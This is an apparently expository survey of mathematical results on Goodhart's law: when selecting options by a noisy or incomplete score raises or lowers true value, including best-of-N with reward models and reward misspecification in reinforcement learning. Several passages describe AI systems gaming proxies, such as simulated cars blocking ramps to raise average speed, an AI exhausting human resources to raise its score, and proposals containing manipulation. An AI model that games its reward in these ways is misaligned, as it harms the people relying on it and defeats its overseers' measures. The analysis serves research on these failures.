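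El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this case to derive a rough limit on selection. An agent should not keep a smaller fraction of options than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true value. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and true value, the agent could select only the top 49%, and with a correlation of 0.99, only the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit doesn't apply to every distribution. In their example with power laws for both true value and error, the ratio was 1/256, but selection did no harm until it reached about the top four-millionth.

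The paper has no analytic solution for log-normal error, so it computes the average numerically. The average appeared to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high, but the paper warns that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary. Log-normal error is subexponential and the true value cannot exceed 1, so by the theorem for heavy-tailed error, the average must eventually approach 0.5.

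### When true value has a maximum

The theorem for light-tailed error assumes that true value has no upper bound. Often it has one, as when an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, settle what happens then for errors whose density p is positive everywhere and reasonably smooth. What matters is the slope

ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x)

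which is the cost in nats of one more unit of error when the error is already x. Let λ be the value that ψ(x) approaches as x grows. The average true value of top-scored options then approaches

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

This is the average of V over the base distribution, with each option's weight multiplied by e^(λV). If λ is infinite, only the best options have weight, and the average tends to the maximum. If λ is zero, the weights don't change, and the average returns to that of unselected options. For values of λ in between, the average levels off at an intermediate value.

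In a simple example, every option is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option with score u is worth either 1, with error u − 1, or 0, with error u. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is worth 1 are p(u − 1) / p(u), and the logarithm of those odds is the area under ψ between u − 1 and u. For very high scores, this area is λ.

Normal error with standard deviation σ has slope x/σ², which grows without bound as x increases, so the odds do too. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail on each side of zero, and with scale 1 its slope is 1 everywhere above zero. The odds therefore stay at e to 1 (about 2.718 to 1), a probability of about 0.73. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a slope of about (ν + 1)/x far out, which approaches zero as x increases, so the odds return towards even.

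| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The three columns are similar at a score of 2. An agent with Student-t errors should prefer an option that scores 2 to one that scores 100.

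The same calculation applies to the hiring manager, even though normally distributed merit has no maximum. With normal errors, the applicant she rated highest out of a thousand had an average true value of 73. If her errors followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation of 10, that average could never exceed about 64, however many applications she read.

Gui and colleagues also find that a higher score never means a worse option on average if and only if log p is concave, or equivalently ψ never decreases. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. For any error distribution that doesn't, there is some pair of possible true values for which the average true value falls at some point as the score rises.

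How quickly an agent approaches these limits matters as much as the limits themselves. With normal error and a true value spread evenly up to its maximum, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so halving it means raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 options to 100 million. With Laplace error, the agent reaches a plateau quickly, and more options don't help after that. With Student-t error and options worth 0 or 1, the best N is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these figures and mainly reduces the agent's gain at the best N.

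In simulations with up to 512 options, Gui and colleagues found that true value peaked and then fell for every Student-t error with six or fewer degrees of freedom, whether the correlation between score and true value was 0.5 or 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at 512 options. The theorem implies that it must come back down in this case too, but too slowly for a decline to appear within 512 options.

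Rare faults can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose an agent's errors are normal, except that a bug makes one score in a million come from a heavy-tailed distribution. When the agent picks the best of a thousand options, the bug can change the average true value of its pick by at most a thousandth of the range of true values. With enough options, the highest score is almost always a faulty one, and the average true value of the pick returns to that of an unselected option. So no test with up to N options can show that selecting from more is safe. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of how often worthless options exceed each score. The steepness of that line at high scores estimates λ, but a fault too rare to appear in the sample won't appear in the plot either.

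### Heavy tails on both sides

Some quantities that people care about, such as start-up profits, are themselves heavy-tailed. If true value has a much heavier tail than error, the theorem for heavy-tailed error applies with V and X swapped, even if error is also heavy-tailed. The average error of top-scored options then falls back to the average across all options, and nearly all of a very high score is true value.

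In intermediate cases, error has the heavier tail but selection still raises the average true value. Let P(V > t) = t^(−a) and P(X > t) = t^(−b). If a exceeds b by more than 1, the theorem applies and selection eventually achieves nothing. If instead a = 3 and b = 2.5, then at a threshold of 10,000 only about one selected option in 100 scores that high because of its true value. Those options are worth 15,000 on average, which brings the average for all selected options to about 150, compared with 1.5 for unselected ones. As the threshold rises, the chance of picking a good option goes to zero while the average true value of selected options goes to infinity. An agent that can choose many times and add up the results should therefore keep raising its threshold, although an agent that chooses only once will almost certainly get far less than it estimated.

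When true value and error both follow power laws and error has the heavier tail, the correlation inside a very selective shortlist is positive if the two exponents differ by less than 1, as in the example above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that it is negative whenever error has the heavier tail, but their formula contains a constant that they describe as positive and that is negative in this range.

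Thomas and Kwa apply their result to a plan for automating alignment research, in which an AI system generates proposals and people keep the ones they rate highest. If the true quality of proposals is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed. If quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not be much heavier-tailed than the quality. Nobody knows which holds, so Thomas and Kwa would aim for light-tailed errors to be safe. They defend independence as a toy assumption because a proposal's optimistic tone can raise its rating without affecting its quality, but they expect real ratings to violate it.

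### The word "catastrophic"

Thomas and Kwa call it catastrophic Goodhart when the average true value of selected options returns to that of unselected ones. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this only puts the agent back where it started. The reader imagined an AI company concluding from the theorem that the worst case does no harm, and continuing at full speed. The reader would reserve "catastrophic" for selection that makes things much worse than average, as when an AI system uses up the resources people live on to raise its score.

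When error is independent of true value, selecting options with high scores does at least as well on average as picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this in a few lines. If the error is fixed at any value x, an option reaches the threshold t only if its true value V is at least t − x, and requiring V to be at least some number can never lower its average. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over all of them.

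The authors replied that they had borrowed the word "catastrophic" from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a neural network losing its ability at one task when it learns another. Such a network does no worse at the old task than an untrained one. They agreed that selection that does harm is the more important problem overall, but other researchers had already formalised it. They thought it more interesting that selection could fail even when error was independent of true value.

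They also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. If the options are a pretrained language model's outputs, a return to the average means that the company's alignment training achieved nothing. If the options are the plans open to a superintelligent system, the authors suggest that an average plan might leave the world in an irreversible random state, which would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

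The reader is right that the theorem only compares selected options with the base distribution and does not show how good that distribution is. But this also weakens the imagined company's conclusion. A hiring manager who ends up with an average applicant still has someone who can do part of the job, but in Thomas and Kwa's simplest model of automated research, the base distribution is every possible string of 10,000 bits, and the average string is gibberish.

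## When error depends on the option

The theorems for independent error treat a score as true value plus a random amount unrelated to the option. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on the forum LessWrong, found this implausible for the cases people usually worry about. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary circumstances, but selection then takes the agent into other circumstances, where score and value may be unrelated or even opposed. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Experts normally judge research proposals well, unless a proposal contains manipulation cleverer than any human could devise. A commenter under the post also thought dependent error was a much more likely cause of catastrophe than independent error with heavy tails.

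Another reader explained why error might be independent and normally distributed. When small disturbances push a complex system slightly away from its usual state, their effects roughly add up, and the result looks like simple noise. But strong selection favors options far from the usual state, where that approximation should not be expected to hold.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* predicts one way that error depends on the option. More complicated or more optimised plans are likely to have larger effects on the world, so their true values vary more. They are also usually harder to evaluate, so the errors in their estimated values vary more. Some are still easy to evaluate. For example, a computer can check a formal proof however ingenious it is.

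With this kind of dependence, a plan with a higher score can have a lower expected true value. Suppose half of all plans are modest, with a standard deviation of 1 for both true value and error. The other half are ambitious, with a standard deviation of 3 for true value and 9 for error. All the averages are zero, and within each group error is normal and independent of true value. A plan that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 0.81, but a plan that scores 5 has one of only 0.53. The plan that scores 5 is almost certainly ambitious, and each point of an ambitious plan's score adds only 0.1 to its expected true value. At higher scores, expected true value rises again, reaching 1 at a score of 10. So if ambitious plans are merely more variable, hard selection still helps eventually, and lasting harm requires a closer connection between error and true value.

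### Error that rises or falls with true value

The simplest such connection is a covariance. Let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero, and call their variances a and b and their covariance c. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of score and true value, and the denominator is the variance of the score. When c is zero, the fraction equals the shrinkage factor α from the independent case.

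Now let a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that the options with the largest overestimates tend to be the worst ones. The fraction is −0.5/2, or −0.25, so each extra unit of score lowers true value by 0.25 and raises error by 1.25, on average. The best-scored of a thousand options is worth about 1.15 less than an average one, and the loss grows without limit as the agent compares more options. Both tails are as light as in the hiring example, where more selection always helped.

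Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a condition that rules this out. If V varies more than X, the average true value of top-scored options grows without limit, whatever the covariance c. This is because c cannot exceed √(ab) in size, which is less than a when a is greater than b, so a + c must be positive. The condition is stricter than necessary. With a = 1, b = 4 and no covariance, average true value still rises by 0.2 per unit of score, and this slope turns negative only when c falls below −a. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the good outcome the benign Goodhart's law because true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score inside the shortlist goes to zero.

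They also find that when V varies more than X, negative covariance raises the expected true value at a given high score. This is correct, but negative covariance also makes high scores rarer. An example with a = 4 and b = 1 shows that the advantage disappears for an agent that compares a fixed number of options.

| Covariance of V and X | True value per unit of score | Average true value of the best-scored of 1,000 |
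|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 6.3 |

Joint normality is a poor model of Kosoy's objection, though, because Kosoy was worried about a score that looks accurate on ordinary options and fails at extreme ones. Under joint normality, average true value is a linear function of the score, so a score that fails at the extremes also fails everywhere else. In the example where average true value falls by 0.25 for each unit of score, score and true value have a correlation of −0.35 across all options, and anyone who checked a reasonable sample of ordinary options would notice.

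Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has heavy-tailed error. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so no option is worth less than zero. In its simplest form, an option worth v gets an error above x, for any x of at least 1, with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x^k − 1))

Better options are therefore less likely to be greatly overestimated. Averaged over all options, the chance of an error above x is x^(−k), a power law. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of the options that pass it approaches t^(−k), which falls to zero, the minimum true value. If the error were independent of true value, that average would instead return to 1, the average for unselected options.

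A larger k gives the error a lighter tail, which helps when error is independent of true value but here makes the selected options worse. At a threshold of 20, they are worth about 1/20 on average if k is 1, and about 1/400 if k is 2. An option has a fair chance of an error of 20 only if v · 20^k is small, so with a larger k, only options closer to worthless have that chance. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this example to be solvable, and nobody has shown that real errors follow it. It does establish that when error depends on true value, the weight of the tails alone doesn't determine whether the selected options are valuable.

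### When bad options have noisier scores

An evaluator whose errors average zero at every true value can still lead the agent to the worst options. Gui and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors whose standard deviation σ(v) depends on the true value v. They assume that true values are bounded and that σ is continuous and largest at a single value. As the number of options grows, the average true value of the best-scored option approaches the value where σ is largest. If that value is below the average of the base distribution, then with enough options the agent does worse on average than it would by picking at random.

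The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score u for an option worth v:

−(u − v)² / 2σ(v)² − log σ(v)

Suppose an option's estimated value is normally distributed around its true value v, with standard deviation σ. When u is very high, a small change in σ changes the log-probability of scoring at least u by an amount proportional to u², while a change in v changes it by an amount proportional only to u. So an option with a slightly wider spread than another is more likely to reach a high enough score, however much lower its true value is.

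Suppose half of the options are worth 0, with an error standard deviation of 1.5, and half are worth 1, with an error standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Chance that the option is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.02 |

An agent that had only seen scores up to 2 would have good reason to think that higher is better. Kosoy described this pattern, which arises from normal errors with no bias. Gui and colleagues also reproduced it in simulations with up to 512 options. Selection did worse than random choice in one case, and scores still ranked options with up to 83% accuracy in one of the failing cases.

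Errors also depend on the option when they are a random percentage of its true value. Their spread is then widest for the options with the largest gains or losses. If the worst possible loss is larger than the best possible gain, selection therefore ends at the worst loss as the search grows without limit. But the search required can be impractically large. For example, if errors have a standard deviation of 10% and values run from −100 to 50, the worst option needs an error of more than ten standard deviations to get a positive score.

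Making an evaluator more accurate can also do harm. A reply in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from a case where true value has a standard deviation of 1 and error is independent with a standard deviation of 2. Each extra point of score then adds 0.2 of true value on average, so an option that scores 50 is worth 10 on average. The reply then removes the error for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. The excellent options are no longer overrated, so mediocre options that still are take the top scores. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The reply suggested that it would fall to 0, but a high score still favours the better options among those with noisy scores. The reply concluded that success with light-tailed error is fragile, because it relies on the evaluator overrating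 good options as much as bad ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi say in their summary that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both true value and error are light-tailed, but they proved this only for jointly normal variables. Under joint normality, the average error can shift with true value, but its variance around that average is b − c²/a for every option. In Gui and colleagues' result, this variance differs between options, so V and X are not jointly normal even though each option's error is normal. Both results are correct, but the summary is too broad, because light tails and a small error variance do not guarantee that every option's error has the same variance.

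### How many options it takes

When an answer is simply correct or incorrect, a short formula estimates how soon the noisier kind takes over. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of incorrect answers normal with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The highest of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The two top scores are therefore about equal when

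m₁ + s₁√(2 log N) = m₀ + s₀√(2 log N)

and solving for N gives the turning point

N* = exp( (m₁ − m₀)² / (2(s₀ − s₁)²) )

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, N* is e⁸, or about 2,981. Halving the difference in standard deviations raises N* to the fourth power, so a developer who slightly misjudges them can be wrong about the safe number of draws by a factor of hundreds.

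Yano and colleagues present N* as a rough scale for the number of draws at which incorrect answers catch up, but it is not the best number of draws. In the example in the table above, where the mean gap is 1 and the spread gap is 0.5, the agent does best with about five draws, picking a correct answer roughly 65% of the time. It is right slightly less than half the time with a hundred draws and about a fifth of the time with a thousand. The formula also ignores how common correct answers are. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, the best correct answer comes from about N/100 draws and the best incorrect one from nearly all N, which favors incorrect answers.

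Going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For normal scores, this depends only on whether correct or incorrect answers have the higher mean, while accuracy after many draws depends on which have the wider spread. As draws increase, accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It falls and then rises when correct answers have a lower mean score but a wider spread. A developer who tried only a few draws would reject such a score, even though it would work well with many.

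Even when drawing more answers eventually leads an agent to choose a correct one, an imperfect score slows the improvement. An agent that could always recognise a correct answer would fail only if none of its N draws were correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues find that with normally distributed scores, the chance of failure falls only roughly as a power of N.

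### Errors of omission

Error can also depend on the option without any randomness, because the estimate leaves out something that matters. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth sets out their model and criticises its assumptions. In the model, a state of the world is a list of n features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. True value V depends on all of them, while the estimate U depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and increasing it uses up some of the agent's fixed supply of resources.

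Their basic theorem is that when U is as high as the budget allows, every feature that U leaves out is at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could lower it without affecting U and spend the freed budget on a feature that U counts. That would raise U, so U could not have been at its maximum.

In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, but the score measures only happiness. The sum 2^(happiness) + 2^(beauty) cannot exceed 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Suppose the world starts with happiness and beauty both at 3, and the agent improves both until it reaches the limit of 20, then keeps raising happiness.

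| Happiness (U) | Beauty | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Most of the loss comes at the end, where gaining the last 0.25 of happiness requires giving up 2 of beauty. The error U − V is minus the amount of beauty, so the score never overrates any state, but it underrates beautiful states enough to rank the ugliest state highest.

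Whether the agent ends up worse off depends on the baseline. If the options are random feasible states, their true value averages about 3.8. The average true value of options with a given score peaks at about 5.1, then falls to 4.25 at the highest possible score, so choosing the top-scoring option is still better than picking at random. Compared with its starting state, a world that starts with 3 of each feature loses 1.75 when the agent chooses that option, while one that starts with 2 of each gains 0.25.

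To guarantee harm more generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any given level of true value, an agent moving steadily in any direction must eventually leave the set of feasible states worth at least that much, either because it exceeds the resource limit or because true value drops too low. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, whichever features are omitted, selection pushes true value to or below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

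Neth objects to the proviso on two grounds. First, features may have floors that prevent the harm. In the world that starts with 2 of each feature, compactness holds, but the agent ends up better off than it started because beauty cannot fall below zero. Second, compactness excludes any true value that has a lower limit. If true value is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states, compactness no longer holds, but the agent still trades away all the beauty and ends up with a worse world.

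Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best feasible state, so the state with the highest score is never the best one. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Selection then eventually leaves the agent worse off than at the start. The world with 3 of each feature satisfies both conditions, but the world with 2 of each satisfies only Minimal Balance. Neither condition depends on the scale of true value.

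Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the omitted features already end up at their minimum under the theorem. But it turns an abstract worry into something people can judge case by case. A university department that rewards publication counts can ask whether any number of papers would make up for having no significant ones. If not, rewarding the count without limit will eventually do harm. The theorem describes only the end point, not how true value changes along the way, so it can't be used to predict when the harm will occur.

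The shortfall from the best attainable state is also the most value the agent should give up to learn and use the true value function. In the happiness example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or 2.39. Giving up some value for better measurement can be worthwhile even where maximising the simple score would improve on the present.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* criticised its assumption of a budget. If every increase in a feature uses up some of the budget, and the agent is always trading features against each other, then efficiency gains and deals that benefit everyone are impossible. In reality, a department could replace a slow ordering system and free up time for both more papers and better ones. The reader therefore found the theorem unsurprising and perhaps misleading, but accepted that no such gains remain once an agent is using its resources as well as possible. Hard selection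 tends to use up easy improvements first, so the criticism gives a good reason to expect simple measures to work for a while, and a weaker one to expect them to work at the extreme.

The model also lets the agent set each feature separately, whereas a real action usually affects many features at once. A shop whose score counts only repeat visits may still treat customers well, because it is hard to get repeat visits otherwise. The omitted features are protected as long as the agent cannot separate them from the ones it counts. A more capable agent can find other ways to raise repeat visits, such as a contract that is difficult to cancel. A score that leaves out a little may therefore be safe for a weak agent but become unsafe as the agent grows more capable, unless the score improves too.

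As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly changing which features the score counts. At each stage, they compute how much true value each feature adds per unit of resources. The score then counts only the features that add the most and the least, and the agent holds all the others constant. The agent can then only move resources from where they do little good to where they do the most, and under compactness it converges to the best feasible state. Neth points out that this requires measuring every feature and knowing how each affects true value, and people use simplified scores because they usually can't do either. Holding the other features constant is just as difficult if nobody can measure them.

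## Why a small average error says little about the best-scored options

In all of these results, the outcome depends on how errors are distributed among high-scoring options. Developers rarely know this distribution, though they usually know the value model's average error on options like those in its data.

A typical value model is a neural network. Training adjusts it until its average error on a set of example options is small, and the developer then measures its average error on unseen examples. If those examples come from the base distribution, the result is a fair estimate of the average error on new options from that distribution. But the agent chooses the option that the model scores highest, which is not a typical one.

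### What an average allows at the top

Let e be the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, under the base distribution. Suppose the agent picks at random from the top fraction q of options. Then

e = q · (average error in the top fraction) + (1 − q) · (average error elsewhere)

The last term cannot be negative, so the average error in the top fraction is at most e/q. With e = 0.01 and q = 0.001, this bound is 10. If true values and scores both run from 0 to 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound gives the developer no information.

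The agent hits the bound exactly when every option outside the top fraction has zero error. Overestimates can produce this pattern because they push the overrated options toward the top. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, and the value model scores 999 of every 1,000 options perfectly and overrates the other by 10. The average error is 0.01. Each overrated option scores at least 10 and no other option scores above 1, so the top thousandth consists of exactly the overrated options.

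Milder errors stay far below the bound. The hiring manager's errors average about 8 points in size across all applicants and about 24 points in the top thousandth by score, a threefold increase where the bound would allow a thousandfold one. A developer can't tell from the average error alone which of these two cases applies.

For best-of-N, the corresponding bound is N times e. An option's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one draw, so the agent picks no option more than N times as often as the base distribution produces it. With N = 1,000 and e = 0.01, the bound is again 10. In the example above, the thousand draws include an overrated option 63% of the time, so the average error of the pick is about 6.3. Rarer and larger errors bring this average closer to the bound. If the value model overrates one option in a million by 10,000, e is still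 0.01, but the average error of the pick is almost exactly 10.

Many developers train on squared error, which penalises rare large mistakes more heavily. Let s be the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error in the top fraction q of options to s/√q. For s = 0.01 and q = 0.001, this is 0.32, much lower than the earlier bound of 10. But a model that overrates one option in a thousand by 10 has an s of 0.32, so its new bound is also 10.

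Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this reasoning to language models. They bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as s√N, where s is the value model's root-mean-square error, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows that fast, apart from logarithmic factors, so mean squared error alone cannot support a much better guarantee. Even with the best choice of N, the bound shrinks only as s^(2/3), so reducing s a thousandfold reduces the bound a hundredfold.

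Developers who train a language model to produce high-scoring answers usually penalize KL divergence from the base distribution. Ideally, the trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(U/β), where U is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that judging the trained model is therefore an exponentially weighted prediction problem, which ordinary regression error does not match. If β is 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other answers by about 22,000.

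### Faults too rare for a test to find

A developer could skip the average and simply try best-of-N, checking the true value of what it picks. Gui and colleagues prove a lemma on invisible tails that limits what such a test can establish. Take two situations in which options at each score rank have the same average true value, except in the top fraction d. The average true value of the best-of-N pick then differs between the two by at most

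(range of true values) · (1 − (1 − d)^N)

The pick can come from the top fraction d only if at least one of the N draws lands there, which has probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. If the two situations differ by the full range everywhere in the top fraction, the difference equals this limit.

| Options compared (N) | Largest effect of a fault in the top thousandth | Largest effect of a fault in the top millionth |
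|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% of the range | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

The rare bug described earlier, which gave one score in a million a heavy-tailed error, is one example of such a fault, but the lemma covers every kind. Suppose tests show true value rising steadily up to N = 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the top hundred-thousandth of options by score are all worthless. These options would change the test results by at most 0.01, which most tests could not detect, yet an agent that compared a million options would almost always pick one of them. A larger test would still miss rarer faults, so extrapolating beyond it requires a further assumption about the tail, such as that its shape does not change abruptly.

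Bounding the error among the top options through the average error also takes far more tests than checking those options directly. Suppose a score is either right or wrong by 1. If n random tests find no wrong score, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of scores are wrong. For the e/q bound to keep the average error in the top thousandth below 0.01, e must be below 0.00001, and showing that takes 300,000 tests that find no wrong score. The developer could instead draw and score 300,000 options and check only the 300 with the highest scores. If all 300 are right, this gives roughly the same guarantee with a thousandth of the checks, provided somebody can tell whether those scores are right.

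In practice, average accuracy can be more informative than these worst cases suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt, and tried to predict where capping the number of answers compared would help. A measure based only on the top eighth of scores ranked a case where the cap helped above one where it didn't 98% of the time. A measure of how well the model ranked answers overall did so 97% of the time, and the difference was within the margin of error. Reward models that were inaccurate among the top-scored answers were mostly inaccurate elsewhere too. This is encouraging for selection among 32 answers, but by the lemma it is no evidence about selection among a million.

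### Estimates that fit and still mislead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for this failure in five simulated environments. In each, they began with a reasonable base policy and confirmed that estimated and true value were correlated across the situations it encountered. They then trained a new policy to maximise the estimate alone. In all five, the new policy achieved less true value than the base policy.

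In their traffic simulation, true value was the negative of total commuting time and the estimate was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. True value fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the original correlation between speed and commuting time.

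Only one of the five estimates was learned, a small reward model for a language model's answers. True value, approximated by a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. Designers wrote the other four estimates by hand. Those four are still relevant to learned estimates because their only connection to true value was a correlation, and a value model that fits its training distribution well also correlates with true value on that distribution.

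Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base distribution. For an agent that picks from the top fraction q, their theorem becomes

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1))]

with both gains in standard deviations above the base average. Suppose r is 0.9 and scores follow a bell curve. The top tenth of options score 1.75 standard deviations above average and the subtracted square root is 1.31, so true value must rise by at least about 0.49 standard deviations. The top hundredth score 2.67 above average, but the square root is now 4.34. The theorem no longer rules out a result worse than picking at random.

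*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of how true value first rises and then falls. The agents act in environments with finitely many states and actions and collect a reward at each step. A policy's value is the sum, over every action in every state, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is therefore a vector with one number for each action in each state. Two reward functions can be compared by the angle between their vectors, after removing differences that no policy could affect. The angle is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way.

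For example, an agent might have a budget of 4, with useful work costing 2 per unit and paperwork costing 1. True value counts only useful work, while the estimate counts both equally, so the angle between them is 45°. The agent starts with neither and raises the estimate fastest by increasing both together, until it has spent the budget on 1.33 units of each. After that, it can raise the estimate only by trading each unit of useful work for two units of paperwork. It ends with 4 units of paperwork, an estimate of 4 and a true value of 0.

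When the angle between the estimated and true reward functions is below 90°, true value must rise at first, as long as the agent starts away from the limits of what is possible. Each time the agent reaches a limit, it has to change direction, and true value may begin to fall. Karwowski and colleagues tested small grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, with 30,400 data points in all. True value fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. They blended randomly drawn pairs of reward functions to get estimates at various angles from the truth, rather than using learned ones, so the 19.3% describes their sample of environments and cannot be read as a failure rate for trained value models.

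They also prove that an agent can avoid the fall if it knows an upper limit θ on the angle. It should stop when the estimate's gain per unit of change in the agent's behaviour drops below sin θ times the length of the estimated reward vector. In the budget example with θ = 45°, this threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 in the first stage and 0.45 in the second, so the agent stops after the first stage, with 1.33 units of useful work.

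The rule prevented every fall in the tests, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to allow for the worst true value within the angle. If paperwork were really worth 0.9 per unit, stopping would leave the agent with 2.5 when continuing would have earned 3.6. The developer also can't get the limit θ from a low training error, because the average error gives almost no weight to states that rarely appear in the data, while the angle weights all states equally. If the developer sets θ too low, the true value can fall as far as it would without the rule.

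### Errors that appear when something searches for them

Image classifiers are the best-known evidence that a model can be accurate on natural inputs but wrong on inputs found by search. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misjudge it, often by changing an image's pixels so slightly that people see no difference. Such inputs are easy to find because an attacker can reuse the calculus that trains the network. Training uses it to compute how to change each of the network's parameters to reduce the error, and the attacker applies it to the pixels instead, to increase the error.

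Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on a problem with a known answer: whether a point lay on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points, so its error rate was almost certainly below one in a million. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, and parts of it crossed the spheres. The network therefore misclassified some points on the same spheres it had trained on, and a search could find these rare errors.

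More data of the same kind may not help if the network's errors come from patterns that really do predict the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, for instance taking birds for bicycles, and then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images recognised ordinary ones well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the label in ordinary images too, though people don't notice them. Nothing in the original training discouraged the network from using such patterns.

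The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers this way and then attacked them with larger changes, up to 30 units on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The attacks still worked, but many now also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for under a second. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

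In 2024, alignment researchers disagreed about how reassuring this was. Optimists argued that adversarial examples come from fragile features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that better and more compute-intensive training can remove them. If so, adversarial examples don't show that neural networks are unable to learn human categories. They also pointed out that image generators draw realistic faces, including details such as nostrils, although nobody listed the features a face needs. Critics replied that a generator asked for a typical face isn't searching for the highest-scoring one, so there was little reason to expect strange results from it.

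The critics' better argument was that adversarial training requires a definition of which changes the attacker may make and correct labels for the results. Both are easy to provide for photographs, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But changing one clause can make a plan disastrous, and an agent searching over plans is not restricted to small edits of familiar ones. People could label unusual plans one at a time, but that is slow, and Gaziv's result shows that small changes can mislead people too. Training a system against itself also seems insufficient, since strong Go programs that learned by self-play still lose to opponents trained to exploit them. The image results are good evidence that training can remove most errors of a kind that someone can specify, but much weaker evidence about a search with no such limits.

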